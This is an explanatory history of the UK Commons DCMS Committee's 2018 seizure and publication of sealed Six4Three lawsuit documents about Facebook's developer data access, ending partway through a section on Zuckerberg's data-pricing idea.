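# The UK Parliament's seizure and publication of the Six4Three Facebook documents

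## The lawsuit, the sealed documents and the parliamentary inquiry, 2012 to October 2018

On 5 December 2018 the UK House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee (the DCMS Committee) published about 250 pages of internal Facebook emails and other documents, and it published more the following February. The documents came from a California lawsuit in which Six4Three, a small American software company, had sued Facebook over the loss of an app called Pikinis. Court orders kept the documents from the public, but the committee obtained them by ordering Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, to hand them over while he was in London on business. The committee was one of the select committees through which MPs examine the work of government departments. It had eleven members from three parties, and Damian Collins, a Conservative, chaired it.

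### What an app could read

The lawsuit concerned what data an outside app could read from Facebook, and about whom. Facebook opened its site to outside developers in 2007, under the name Facebook Platform, and launched the Graph API in April 2010. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests that one program can send to another. An app could use the Graph API to request data about a user and the user's connections.

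In the complaint that began the case, Six4Three (2015) described how apps obtained data from Facebook. Once a user gave an app permission, it could call on various "endpoints", each of which returned one type of information, such as a birthdate, favourite athletes or photos. Some endpoints also covered the user's friends, and one returned the photos those friends had chosen to share with the user. One person's permission therefore gave the app access to material from everyone on that person's friend list, including people who had never heard of the app.

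According to the California Court of Appeal in *Six4Three v. Facebook* (2025), an app could read the data of a user's friends unless the friends' privacy settings blocked it. But in 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that choosing "Friends Only" did not keep a person's information away from apps that their friends used. Ashkan Soltani, a technologist who worked on that investigation, later told MPs that the privacy settings did not apply to apps at all until 2012, and that Facebook added controls afterwards (DCMS Committee, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*, 2019). If he is right, friends could keep their photos out of Pikinis only if they knew the setting existed and changed it.

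Kramer set up Six4Three in late 2012, and in December the company registered as a Facebook developer and accepted Facebook's terms. Its iPhone app, Pikinis, requested the photos that a user's friends had shared on Facebook and used image-recognition software to pick out the ones with swimwear. In its complaint, Six4Three described this as finding friends "at the beach or in the summer", but its marketing was more explicit. The Star's *Facebook secrets in bikini app flap stir international intrigue* (2018) describes an online advert in which a man in a bar points his phone at women and makes their clothes disappear, leaving them in bikinis.

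The app cost $1.99 and included a limited number of searches a month. Unlimited searches cost between $1.99 for a month and $9.99 for a year. Six4Three claimed to have sold about 5,000 copies. Facebook (2017) told the court that Six4Three had offered the app free for months and could show no more than $412 in total sales, roughly 200 purchases at the basic price. Most of the 5,000 copies may have been free, although Six4Three described them as sold.

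Facebook did not charge developers for the data. It made its money from advertising, which brought in substantially all of its $55.8 billion revenue in 2018, according to the FTC (2019). Apps helped indirectly by giving people more reasons to use the site.

### The 2014 change and the claim against Facebook

On 30 April 2014, at Facebook's annual developer conference, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would end apps' access to much of this data. Version 2.0 of the Graph API would not give ordinary apps data about their users' friends, or even the full friend list. Existing apps could keep using the old version for another year. On 20 January 2015, Facebook told Six4Three by email that it must "upgrade" Pikinis by 30 April.

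Apps that used friends' data for an extra feature could drop the feature and carry on, but Pikinis only searched friends' photos, so it had nothing to upgrade to. Six4Three wrote to Facebook on 16 March asking it to keep the photos endpoint open. Six4Three said it got no reply, and on 10 April, twenty days before the cut-off, it sued Facebook in the Superior Court of San Mateo County.

Six4Three's 2015 claim was fairly modest. The company argued that Facebook had promised developers open and equal access, that Six4Three had spent about $1.15 million in capital and unpaid executive labour relying on that promise, and that Facebook should either keep the promise or pay. Its main legal theory was promissory estoppel, under which a court can hold someone to a promise that another person reasonably relied on. Six4Three also accused Facebook of unfair competition and of interfering with its contracts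 with users. Sophos News (2018) said the 2015 suit alleged that Facebook cut off data to force developers to buy advertising, but that allegation appeared only in later versions of the complaint.

By January 2018 Six4Three was on its fifth amended complaint, and the case had become much larger. Six4Three (2018) now accused Facebook, Zuckerberg and five other executives of a "bait-and-switch" aimed at tens of thousands of software companies. It alleged that Zuckerberg decided in 2012 to shut out apps that competed with Facebook or its close partners, and hid the decision until April 2014 while Facebook went on encouraging developers to build. Even then, it alleged, he did not disclose that the data would stay available to certain companies. It also alleged that Facebook had threatened to cut off companies' access unless they bought advertising, handed over intellectual property, shared their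 own data or sold themselves cheaply. Six4Three pleaded nearly all of this "upon information and belief", the phrase American plaintiffs use for what they believe but do not know at first hand.

Facebook publicly cited privacy as its reason. In Six4Three's paraphrase, Facebook claimed that apps rarely used the data in question, or that such access violated users' trust and their control over their information. Six4Three called this a "fabricated narrative" that had played no part in the real decision.

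Facebook also relied on its contract in court. The terms Six4Three accepted in 2012 included the sentence "We can limit your access to data" and capped Facebook's liability at the greater of $100 and what the developer had paid it in the previous year. Six4Three was asking for nearly $100 million. In its 2017 motion, Facebook asked the judge to apply the cap to three of the claims, an argument that did not depend on the reason for the change.

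Both accounts of Facebook's motive could be true, because closing off friends' data could protect users and hurt competitors at once. Pikinis was a strong example of why users needed that protection. But if Facebook went on supplying the same data to companies it favoured, privacy cannot have been its only reason. Internal emails might settle the question, which public announcements could hardly do.

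### How the emails reached the court file

Six4Three got the emails through discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. Early in the case the two companies had agreed a protective order covering confidential material, which the court approved. The California Court of Appeal set out the order's terms in *Six4Three, LLC v. Facebook, Inc* (2020). Either side could label a document Confidential or Highly Confidential. Lawyers could show Confidential documents to their client's principals and to witnesses, but not to outsiders. They could not show Highly Confidential documents even to the client's directors, officers or employees, so Six4Three's lawyers were allowed to read Facebook's most sensitive emails but its founder, Kramer, was not.

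A party could object to a label at any time, and the other side then had 20 days to ask the court to uphold it. Six4Three complained repeatedly in its appeal briefs that Facebook had overused the labels, but the appeal judges found no sign that Six4Three had ever used this procedure to challenge them.

The emails entered the court file because of an anti-SLAPP motion. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", and California's statute lets defendants ask a judge to strike out weak claims that arise from protected speech before they face the expense of a full case. The judge first decides whether the claims arise from protected activity. If they do, the plaintiff must show a probability of winning, with evidence rather than allegations. Facebook and its six executives both filed such motions, so Six4Three had to produce its evidence well before any trial. Much of that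 evidence consisted of Facebook's own documents.

In May 2018 one of Six4Three's lawyers, David Godkin, filed a declaration with more than 200 exhibits, many of them copies of documents that Facebook had labelled Confidential or Highly Confidential. He filed a redacted version publicly and the full version conditionally under seal, which kept it from the public while the judge decided whether to seal it permanently. Facebook asked the judge to seal the confidential exhibits, and media organisations asked him to unseal what Six4Three had submitted. By then the existence of the emails was publicly known. PYMNTS's *Facebook Gets Hit With Anticompetitive Lawsuit By App Developer* had relayed a Financial Times report that Six4Three wanted the court to release them.

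The judge decided both motions without relying on the exhibits. In July 2018 he rejected Facebook's motion because the company had filed it too late. He granted the executives' motion because Six4Three's opposition exceeded a 15-page limit, but the appeal court later reversed that ruling.

That left many confidential documents in the court file. Before a hearing in October 2018, the judge said he intended to strike many of the exhibits on his own initiative. After the hearing, he struck 182 of them in whole or in part, because they were irrelevant or because Six4Three had submitted entire documents when only a page or two was relevant. He also sealed 22 exhibits in full and some pages from four deposition transcripts.

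People usually call the whole collection "the sealed documents", as the DCMS Committee did, but the label is a bit loose. An order striking an exhibit removes it from the material before the court, and a sealing order stops the public from reading it in the court's file. Neither governed what Six4Three could do with its own copies. The appeal judges said explicitly in 2020 that the sealing order did not restrict the conduct of Six4Three or Kramer, and that the limits on disclosure came from the protective order. They did not decide whether the sealing order was too broad.

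### The inquiry in London

The DCMS Committee began an inquiry into "fake news" in September 2017, and later renamed it because politicians had started using the phrase for any report they disliked. UK Parliament's list of publications for *Disinformation and 'fake news'* shows that the committee's first published letter to Zuckerberg, in October 2017, was about Russian-linked accounts; data privacy was not yet an obvious subject of the inquiry.

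The committee's inquiry changed direction in March 2018, when news organisations reported allegations that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had harvested data from up to 50 million Facebook users for use in campaigns. The committee concluded that Facebook's policies had made this possible, and that most users had no idea that developers unknown to them could access their data. Six4Three's app, Pikinis, had relied on the same weakness in those policies.

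Facebook officials had already given evidence to the committee in Washington that February. On 20 March Collins wrote to Zuckerberg that their answers had understated the risk of companies taking data without consent and had been "misleading to the Committee". City A.M.'s *Mark Zuckerberg has been called to appear in front of MPs* quotes his request for someone senior enough to explain a "catastrophic failure of process", preferably Zuckerberg himself. Rebecca Stimson, Facebook's head of public policy in the UK, declined on his behalf on 26 March. According to Verdict, she offered either Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, or Chris Cox, the chief product officer. (Cox was one of the executives whom Six4Three was suing.)

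Schroepfer appeared before the committee on 26 April and answered questions for about five hours. The committee was not satisfied and sent 39 more. On 1 May it warned that Zuckerberg did not normally come under Parliament's jurisdiction but would "the next time he enters the country", and that it might then issue a formal summons, as quoted in the Open Rights Group's *ORG policy update 4 May 2018* (2018). Facebook answered the written questions on 14 May. Stimson wrote that Zuckerberg had "no plans to meet with the committee or travel to the UK". The committee never reached Zuckerberg this way, but six months later it applied the same principle to Kramer, that a foreign businessman comes under Parliament's jurisdiction by entering Britain.

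Collins tried again on 31 October, this time with Bob Zimmer, chair of the equivalent Canadian committee. They invited Zuckerberg to a joint session of several parliaments in London on 27 November, and pointed out that he had found time for the US Congress and the European Parliament (Collins and Zimmer, 2018, *‘International grand committee’ hearing*). Facebook declined on 2 November. The chairs asked again on 7 November, joined by Australia, Argentina and Ireland, and Facebook declined again on 12 November. Collins said the repeated refusals made Zuckerberg "look like he's got something to hide" (UK Parliament, 2018, *Mark Zuckerberg ‘not able' to attend unprecedented international joint hearing in London*). On 16 November the chairs offered to let him appear by video link and asked for an answer by 19 November.

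The committee later counted three refusals, but there were four, in letters dated 26 March, 14 May, 2 November and 12 November. Facebook had responded to Parliament by sending a senior executive and written answers, but the MPs wanted the person who had made the decisions.

The Six4Three documents offered another way to get the same information. The DCMS Committee justified taking them by saying that they "related specifically to the serious issues of data privacy" in its inquiry, and it thought regulators would want them too. In 2011 Facebook had settled the FTC's complaint by agreeing to get users' consent before sharing their data with third parties, yet apps continued to read friends' data until the 2014 change took effect. The committee described the documents as running from 2012 to 2014, most of the period between the settlement and the change, so they might show what Facebook's managers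 knew about the access they were allowing and what they thought it was worth. On 19 November, the day the video-link offer expired, the committee ordered Kramer to produce them.

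## How the committee obtained the documents, and the dispute over its methods, November 2018

Kramer had refused or ignored requests for more than two weeks before the order of 19 November. Six4Three's *Plaintiff's Brief in Response to November 20, 2018 Order* (2018) gives the most detailed account. The company's lawyers filed it a week later to explain to the California judge how Facebook's documents had reached London. It relies on declarations by Kramer and two of the lawyers, all of whom had reason to worry about what the judge would do.

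Collins wrote to Kramer on 3 November to ask for the documents. Carole Cadwalladr, who had covered the Cambridge Analytica story for the Guardian and the Observer, had told him what kinds of documents were in the case. Kramer replied the next day that the protective order covered them and that he would have to notify Facebook if Collins ordered him to produce them. The committee's clerk asked again on 6 and 8 November, and Kramer refused again on 12 November. The next day Collins asked for anything unrestricted and got no answer.

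### How the power works, and where it stops

Committees have the power to send for persons, papers and records. Andrew Kennon, the Commons' Clerk of Committees from 2011 to 2016, writes in *The DCMS Committee, Facebook and parliamentary powers and privilege* (2018) that committees begin with informal requests and that almost all witnesses comply at that stage. If a witness does not comply, the committee can make a formal order. If the witness disobeys the order, the committee can publish a special report telling the House.

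A committee cannot punish anyone itself. In a letter to Six4Three's lawyers, the DCMS Committee explained that the House would next vote on whether to refer the case to its Committee of Privileges, which could investigate and propose a penalty for contempt. It added that there was no procedure for appealing against a committee's order, or even for responding to one, and that "once made, it must be complied with."

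Parliament can't enforce these powers against someone who stays abroad. In 2011 Irene Rosenfeld, the US-based chief executive of Kraft Foods, refused to appear before the Commons business committee to discuss Kraft's takeover of Cadbury. Kennon notes that no one could have served an order on her outside the UK, and the assumption is that she avoided visiting. Rupert Murdoch did obey a summons over phone-hacking that year, presumably because he had British businesses. So Kramer could keep refusing Collins without consequences as long as he stayed out of Britain.

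CJR's *British parliament drops the kid gloves in Facebook fight* (2018) called the jurisdiction over Kramer "questionable" because he was an American who happened to be in London on business, but this objection is weak because countries normally apply their laws to visitors. The Hansard Society has noted that Parliament claimed the power to compel anyone within its jurisdiction. The documents were also within Parliament's reach because Kramer had copies on his laptop, although he later said he had not known they were there.

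### Three days in London

Kramer arrived on 19 November for meetings unrelated to Six4Three and found the committee's order in his email. It gave him until 5pm the next day to produce unredacted copies of Six4Three's opposition to the anti-SLAPP motion, "along with any documents or notes" relating to it. Six4Three had assembled Facebook's emails for this filing.

Under the protective order, Six4Three had to notify Facebook of outside demands like this, and Facebook then had to seek relief in the jurisdiction the demand came from. Six4Three's lawyers sent the notice the same day and told Collins that Kramer could not comply. Facebook went to the court in San Mateo rather than a British one. A British court probably could not have helped, since the committee recognised no appeal, but Facebook could at least have written to the committee. Two days later, Collins told Kramer that he had heard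 nothing from the company.

That evening, Facebook's lawyers asked why Kramer would have the unredacted filing, which contained Highly Confidential material he was not allowed to see. His lawyers looked into it and found that the legal team had been keeping such documents in a Six4Three Dropbox account that Kramer administered. They began moving the files to a system he could not access, but did not realise that the account was also saving copies to his laptop.

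On 20 November someone from the committee delivered a paper copy of the order to Kramer's hotel room. He refused to comply and went to his meetings. In California, Judge V. Raymond Swope stayed the submission of the documents and asked the parties questions, including what authority the committee had to overrule his orders without first coming to him. Kramer's lawyers forwarded this to him, and he understood that it barred him from handing anything over. Meanwhile, Collins reissued the committee's order with a new deadline of 11am on 21 November.

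At 9am that day the Serjeant at Arms followed Kramer into the hotel lobby and gave him the new order. Kramer refused again. At 11am the committee met and instructed Collins to report Kramer to the House, and Collins emailed Kramer that "the process of investigation will commence". The Culture, Media and Sport Committee published its special report, *Mr Kramer's failure to comply with the Committee's Order* (2018), at 2.30pm.

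Kramer says he acted on his own initiative. He looked the matter up on Google, concluded that ignoring an investigation by a national government might be a crime, and went to Parliament without calling a lawyer. He says he still meant to refuse and wanted to persuade Collins that the committee could not force him. Staff took him to Collins's office, where he spent two hours hearing about the investigation and the penalties. He then "panicked", according to the brief. He opened his laptop and, as one of Collins's staff watched the screen, searched the Dropbox folder for file names that seemed to match the order. He copied the files to a USB drive without opening them and gave the drive to Collins.

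Kramer skipped his remaining meetings and went straight to the airport. The next morning, the committee confirmed by letter that he had complied and that it would not pursue the contempt. Kramer did not tell his lawyers, who learned of the handover only after the committee wrote to them on 23 November. They asked Collins to return the files unread, but he replied that he had "already viewed" them.

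### Did anyone march him to Parliament?

Press accounts were more dramatic. According to the Observer, which broke the story, the Serjeant gave Kramer a final warning and two hours to comply, and when he failed to, he was escorted to Parliament and warned that he risked fines and imprisonment. Press Gazette's *MP leading UK 'fake news' inquiry seizes internal Facebook documents* (2018) repeated this account. Computer Weekly's *Unprecedented actions by Commons committee augur badly for Facebook* said the Serjeant "effectively arrested" Kramer and "frogmarched him to Parliament".

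The reported two-hour deadline is correct, but an officer probably did not escort Kramer through London. Kramer was trying to convince a judge that he had acted under pressure, and an escort would have been his best evidence, so he is unlikely to have left it out and said that he walked in by himself. The story may have arisen because staff took him from the entrance to Collins's office.

This also affects how irregular the operation was. Computer Weekly noted that the House would normally consider a report of contempt before instructing the Serjeant, but Collins sent him without waiting for that, apparently with the Speaker's consent. Delivering a letter was much less extraordinary than arresting a witness in that way would have been, although the closest precedent the Commons authorities could find was the case of the Maxwell brothers, who gave in to a committee in 1992 under threat of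 contempt. Collins called the move "unprecedented" to the Observer, but he told the Financial Times, in an article republished by BusinessDay, that sending the Serjeant was "unusual" though not unprecedented.

It is harder to know what Collins and his staff said in that office. According to Kramer, they told him he was now in contempt of Parliament and could face fines and possibly prison, and he did not know whether he was free to leave or to fly home. Kennon thought it "inconceivable" that any official would have had authority to threaten him with either penalty, but that comment did not cover Collins, who was an MP. The committee's letter of 23 November said that the House's punishments had "in the past included imprisonment, fines and admonishment", and that it had used these powers sparingly in modern times. If Kramer was told the same thing in person, the statement was accurate, but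 a frightened visitor could easily have taken it for a threat. If anyone told him he was already in contempt, that was wrong, because only the House could decide that and it had not considered his case.

The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee later described the handover in a single sentence, saying that Kramer complied "rather than risk being found to be in contempt of Parliament", which fits Kramer's own account of his motive. The committee acknowledged that a California court had sealed the documents but did not mention the two hours Kramer had spent in Collins's office.

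### Did Kramer want to hand them over?

Facebook did not believe that Kramer had simply panicked, and parts of his story are odd. He took a laptop and a USB drive to a meeting where he intended to refuse to hand over the documents. He says he did not know he could open the files, but he had told Cadwalladr at an earlier meeting that they were in cloud storage. His lawyers say that after Facebook's letter of 19 November they confirmed he had never reviewed the confidential files. They presumably did so by asking him, which would have strongly suggested to him that he could open them.

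Kramer had also been in touch with Cadwalladr and Collins for some time. Cadwalladr met him in London in May 2018 and asked repeatedly for documents, and each time he told her that he needed permission from the court or Facebook. In August, in California, she offered to raise the case with Collins, the committee's chair, and Kramer said he was willing to talk to him. Kramer wrote to Collins first, emailing him a summary of the public allegations on 1 October, a month before Collins asked him for anything. His reply of 4 November, that he would have to notify Facebook if he received an order, can be read as either a refusal or a tip about what to send.

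Six4Three wanted people to know what was in the emails. Meyer (2018), in *Facebook Outraged at British Parliament's 'Unprecedented' Seizure of Internal Emails*, reports that earlier in November it had filed papers claiming the emails showed that Facebook had lied to Congress about Cambridge Analytica. Blumberg (2019), in *Facebook Turns Tables on Bikini App Maker Over Document Leaks*, reports that in 2019 Swope found evidence that Six4Three and its lawyers had made a concerted effort to pitch the confidential material to Parliament and the media.

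That doesn't quite settle what happened on 21 November. Kramer had refused the committee in writing before his trip, and he refused twice more in London. He would have done so whether he wanted the documents out and needed an excuse, or was trying to obey the judge until he became too frightened. He may well have been glad that the documents came out and still have been frightened when he copied them.

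How the committee found him is also unclear. On 17 November he told Cadwalladr about the trip, she suggested meeting, and he sent her a calendar invitation with his hotel's address. He says he told no one else the hotel's name. His lawyers plainly wanted the judge to infer that she had passed it on, but a CNN report republished by Citizen Digital noted that the filing contained no evidence of this, and Cadwalladr declined to comment. CNN also disclosed that it and the Guardian had earlier asked the court to unseal the documents, without success. Techdirt's *Exec Who Had Sealed US Court Docs Seized By UK Parliament* argued that a journalist who conspires with the government to seize documents goes well over an ethical line, and asked how people would feel if a reporter got the Trump administration to do the same to Amazon. The question is fair, but it assumes that she conspired. The evidence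 shows that she told Collins about the documents, but not that she helped plan the order.

### The letters of 25 November and the committee's legal position

Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president and member of the House of Lords, wrote to Collins on Sunday 25 November. He said the California court might consider the matter as early as the next day, and suggested that everyone wait for Six4Three's explanation and any directions from the judge. Facebook also asked the committee not to read the documents and to return them. The committee published the exchange that afternoon.

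Collins replied that the House could order documents within UK jurisdiction and that a committee could publish them under parliamentary privilege. He said the committee wanted to know how Facebook had enforced its policies on sharing data with developers, and whether the policies in the documents were "consistent with the public statements the company has made". He told the Observer that Facebook had misled the committee about Russian activity and had not said who knew what about Cambridge Analytica, and when.

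Collins's legal position was strong. Kennon explained that if the committee published the documents as evidence for a current inquiry, UK courts would not intervene, because they do not question proceedings in Parliament. Facebook could have succeeded only by showing that publication was not a parliamentary proceeding, for instance because the full committee had never formally agreed to it. The Supreme Court had applied a limit of this kind in 2010, when it allowed the prosecution of three former MPs for expenses fraud because an expenses claim is not a proceeding in Parliament. But Kennon expected the committee's clerks to have got the formalities right, and he did not think the California courts could act against the committee either.

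The seal was therefore no legal obstacle to the committee, but it might still have been a reason for restraint. Under its sub judice rule, the Commons does not discuss cases awaiting a decision in the UK courts. Kennon wrote that the rule would have prevented the committee from even seeking the papers if the Six4Three case had been before an English court. The rule does not cover foreign courts such as the one in California, but its purpose, to keep legislatures and courts out of each other's way during a live case, seems to apply just as well to them.

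Supporters of the committee thought Facebook had left it little choice. One contributor to City A.M.'s *Was it right for MPs to use obscure parliamentary powers* cited the privacy of more than a million British citizens and Facebook's lack of cooperation. Sophie Jarvis of the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that seizing documents from a travelling businessman was "an overreach that is as chilling as it is bizarre". Six4Three's lawyers had twice told the committee to ask Facebook for the documents. Collins had little reason to expect this to work after a year of unsatisfactory answers, and an order would not have covered files that Facebook kept in California.

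The strongest complaint concerns the threat behind the order. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone in 1880, and Kennon said that human rights principles now prevented it from reviving either power without legislation. Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, had already refused to give evidence to the same inquiry and then ignored an order from the House itself. The Privileges Committee had had his case since June 2018. The House admonished him in April 2019, and within four months he was the prime minister's chief adviser.

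Kramer could not be expected to know any of this. *Written evidence of Professor Tom Hickman QC and Harry Balfour-Lynn*, submitted to a later parliamentary inquiry, criticised the continuing uncertainty over whether Parliament could fine or imprison outsiders. It argued that it was wrong in principle to leave people in that position while requiring documents from them that might be damaging, or even unlawful, to hand over. Kramer's case fits this criticism closely, since he handed over the documents largely because he did not know how weak Parliament's power was.

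Kennon thought the episode showed that the Commons' powers to obtain evidence could work in practice, and he doubted that it would turn out badly in the short term. But he feared that it might weaken the long-term case for powers that Parliament needs, and said it did "not feel like a good precedent."

### Kramer before the California court

Parliamentary privilege protected the committee but not Kramer, who was bound by the protective order and would have to answer for breaking it when he returned home. His only real defence was that another country had forced him to break it.

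In its brief, Six4Three appealed to comity, the principle that courts should respect the laws and interests of other countries. It relied mainly on a 1987 US Supreme Court case about French aircraft companies. French law made it a crime for them to disclose certain information, but the Court held that American courts could still order them to disclose it after weighing factors such as the importance of the evidence, its origin, whether it could be obtained another way, and the interests of both countries. Six4Three admitted that this was the reverse of Kramer's situation and that it could find no closer case. The case does make it harder to object to the committee's actions, since American courts also claim the power to make people produce documents that a foreign country has told them to keep secret. But the Court did not hold that a party may break an American court's order because a foreign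 parliament has told him to.

Kramer did face conflicting legal commands, which the brief called an "impossible choice" between violating British law and violating the judge's order, but the risk was much greater in California. The process in London would probably have ended in a reprimand and some embarrassment in front of his business contacts, while the California judge had contempt powers she could enforce against him and his lawsuit. Kramer misjudged which risk was greater, and he never hired a British lawyer, who could have quickly corrected him. His company told the court that it did not condone or approve of what he had done.

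The hearing took place on Friday 30 November, three days after Collins used one of the emails to question Allan in public. "What has happened here is unconscionable," Swope told Kramer and his lawyers of their conduct, according to Fortune's *Six4Three Exec Ordered to Surrender Laptop After Facebook Leak* (2018). He said they could not serve other needs, whatever those were, "when there's a court order preventing you". He made no ruling against the committee. The Daily Dot reported that he gave Kramer until noon the next day to surrender all his electronic devices.

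Facebook had asked for a finding of contempt. Swope did not make one, but said he might do so later and impose sanctions. In the meantime, a forensics team would examine the laptops of Kramer and his lawyers to find out what had gone to London. Facebook accused the lawyers of complicity, arguing that Kramer could have reached the sealed files only if they had given him access. The lawyers' account of the shared Dropbox folder partly supports this, although they called the access a mistake. Swope also wanted the laptop of Thomas Scaramellino, an investor in Six4Three and a member of its legal team, but nobody knew where he was that day.

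Kramer's lawyers told Judge Swope that they could no longer represent Kramer because he had broken the order without consulting them. Swope made them stay on until the matter was resolved. Collins, who did not answer to the court, hoped to publish the documents within the week.

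## What the published emails say, and Facebook's reply, December 2018 to February 2019

Collins first used the documents in public on 27 November 2018, when parliamentarians from nine countries met in London and Facebook sent Richard Allan to answer their questions. According to the transcript, the DCMS International Grand Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), Collins said a Facebook engineer had reported in October 2014 that entities with Russian IP addresses were using a Pinterest key to pull more than 3 billion data points a day from Facebook. He asked whether Facebook had told any outside body. Allan did not know, but promised an answer. He called the emails "at best partial and at worst potentially misleading".

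Facebook replied the same day, telling the Guardian that the engineers had looked further and "found no evidence of specific Russian activity", according to the paper's live blog, archived by News Sniffer. Facebook then released the follow-up emails. According to Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018), the engineers had realised that the "billions" of requests were only about 6 million, all legitimate and from Pinterest itself. By then The Times had run the headline "Facebook was warned of Russian data harvesting in 2014, says MP", preserved in press cuttings held by the Danish parliament, the Folketing.

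Collins's number and Facebook's may not measure the same thing, since Collins spoke of data points and Facebook of requests, and one request can return many data points. But the question was alarming because of the possible Russian involvement, which the engineers had ruled out, so Facebook's complaint about cherry-picking was fair here. It is unclear whether Collins overlooked the follow-up emails or never had them.

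Facebook had all of its own emails and could have corrected any other exhibit in the same way. Its reply to the December release included explanations and the text of one old policy, but no further emails. Allan had told the MPs that Facebook had no duty to publish its internal arguments. That is reasonable, but it means readers have to trust Facebook's account of much of the missing context.

### Who chose the pages

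The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee published the first batch at 2.30pm on 5 December 2018 and the second at 12.01am on 18 February 2019, alongside its final report. Collins said on Twitter that the emails raised "important questions about how Facebook treats users' data", according to a Reuters report in The Jordan Times. According to another Reuters report, CIO's *Facebook gave preferential access to data to certain companies* (2018), 223 of the roughly 250 pages in the first batch were internal communications. These communications ran into 2015, although the committee described the documents as ending in 2014.

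Several people had filtered the emails before the public saw them. Six4Three's lawyers picked exhibits to help win a lawsuit, Kramer copied the files whose names seemed to match the order, and the committee published what it called a small proportion of the evidence. *Summary of key issues from the Six4Three files*, Collins's note at the front of the December release, set out six issues and quoted short extracts under each. Facebook replied to all six on the day of the release.

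### Whitelisting

Collins's first claim was that Facebook had "clearly" made whitelisting agreements with certain companies, which therefore "maintained full access to friends data" after the 2014–15 changes. He added that it was unclear whether users had consented or how Facebook chose the companies. PBS's *UK accuses Facebook of giving certain companies preferential access to users data* attributed this to the committee, but it came from a note in Collins's name. The committee adopted it almost word for word in February.

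Most of the emails he quoted date from the last months before the old Graph API closed on 30 April 2015. Konstantinos Papamiltiadis, Facebook's director of platform partnerships, wrote many of them.

Badoo, a dating company, had complained in September 2014 that losing friends' data would badly damage its apps. In January 2015 Papamiltiadis told Badoo that his colleagues had approved a new API, with the working name "Hashed Anon All Friends", that would return identifiers for each Badoo user's Facebook friends. Friends who also used the app would have ordinary IDs, and the rest would appear as one-way hashes, scrambled codes that the app could not turn back into names. Badoo could still use the codes to work out how people were connected and whom to recommend. On 5 February Papamiltiadis wrote that Facebook had whitelisted Badoo, Hot or Not and Bumble for the API. The next day he said Badoo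 had already made 100 requests, so there is evidence that it used the API.

Papamiltiadis told the taxi company Lyft on 30 March that its app "has been whitelisted for All Mutual Friends access". According to The Jordan Times, Lyft wanted to show people sharing a car which friends they had in common, as an "ice breaker", even if those friends did not use Lyft. Facebook agreed because this would make riders feel safer.

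In an email of 13 February, Netflix told Facebook that it expected access to "all friends, not just connected friends". That suggests a full friend list, but it is only Netflix's description of what it would receive.

The Airbnb email is weaker evidence. On 18 March Papamiltiadis sent the company instructions for the Hashed Friends API, wrote "Let us know if this would be of interest to you", and added that Airbnb would first have to sign an agreement. The email does not show that Airbnb accepted the offer or received any data.

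These four exhibits concern who a user's friends were. None shows the full access to friends' data, including photos, birthdays and likes, that the old Graph API had provided. Facebook made this distinction in its reply, saying it had sometimes let developers see a friend list but that this was "not friends' private information". Later that day, it added that the list meant names and profile pictures. The Hashed Friends API gave developers less than this for people who did not use the app. Collins's wording therefore went further than the emails he chose to support it.

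Facebook's distinction did not settle the matter. Ordinary developers lost access to the full friend list, among other things, in the change, and EFF, the American digital rights group, noted that companies as large as Ticketmaster were among those refused. A person who had never used Lyft might also reasonably object to Lyft learning who their friends were.

The emails also don't fit Facebook's description of the arrangements as short-term extensions while developers updated their apps. Facebook gave Badoo a newly built API and explained by email how the API would treat people who logged in after Badoo had moved to version 2. Papamiltiadis told Tinder that two new APIs would let it "maintain parity of the product in the new API world". These APIs look like replacements for what the apps were losing. Reuters could not establish when the agreements ended.

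Allan had given the MPs two accounts of whitelisting. One was that some developers needed more time and got a "soft landing", and that all of them had since moved to version 2. The other, which fits the 2015 emails better, was that big-name services added particular value and could negotiate their own terms, partly because they had proper data protection operations.

In February, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee quoted the standard contract, the Private Extended API Addendum, under which Facebook could open extra APIs to a developer "in its sole discretion" and withdraw them "for convenience at any time". These APIs could provide data or functions that other developers did not have, including photo and video upload, messaging and phonebook connections. A whitelisted app therefore did not necessarily receive any data about a user's friends.

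The committee said all whitelisted companies used this contract, but one of its own exhibits contradicts that. In August 2013 a Facebook employee asked whether Royal Bank of Canada had signed the agreement when Facebook whitelisted the bank. Her colleague Sachin Monga replied that they "did not sign an extended API agreement" and asked, "Should they have?"

The other addition was an email discussion from November 2013, which the committee said revealed that Facebook was managing 5,200 whitelisted apps. The figure shows that special access was routine, but it cannot be the number of apps that kept friends' data after the change, because the discussion took place five months before Facebook announced the change and well over a year before it took effect. Facebook also seems to have had trouble keeping track of special access. In September 2013 Simon Cross, who worked on product partnerships,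 listed three whitelisting mechanisms to audit and said he never wanted to repeat the exercise.

Ashkan Soltani, the former FTC technologist, gave better evidence of broad access. He had not planned to testify on 27 November, but did so because he thought Allan's evidence that morning was misleading. He told the DCMS International Grand Committee that a BlackBerry app he had helped the New York Times test that year could read information about a user's friends even when the privacy settings were set to give apps nothing. He said Facebook had whitelisted such apps by marking them in its database as pre-installed for every user, which let them skip the consent step.

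Soltani thought Allan's account was "generally true" apart from whitelisted apps and instant personalisation, a programme that automatically sent users' details to sites such as Yelp. With those included, he called the account deceitful. His evidence comes much closer to Collins's claim of "full access", but he relied on public information and his own tests, and he had tested BlackBerry, not Lyft, Netflix or Badoo.

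Two weeks after the December release, the New York Times reported from a separate set of documents that Facebook had given more than 150 companies special access to user data. According to MIT Technology Review's summary, *Facebook gave more than 150 companies special access to your data* (2018), Netflix and Spotify could read users' private messages, and Microsoft could see the names of virtually all users' friends without consent. In one of the Six4Three emails, from October 2013, Cross mentions that a colleague had recently whitelisted Netflix for the messages API. For some companies, Collins's claim may have been closer to the truth than he could prove from his exhibits.

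### Paying for friends' data

Collins also wrote that raising revenue from major developers was "one of the key drivers" of the changes. On 7 October 2012, Zuckerberg had outlined a possible way to raise revenue from developers. Logging in with Facebook and posting to it would be free, but reading data, "including friends", would cost developers perhaps $0.10 per user each year. They could offset the fee by buying adverts from Facebook, showing its adverts in their apps or using its payment system.

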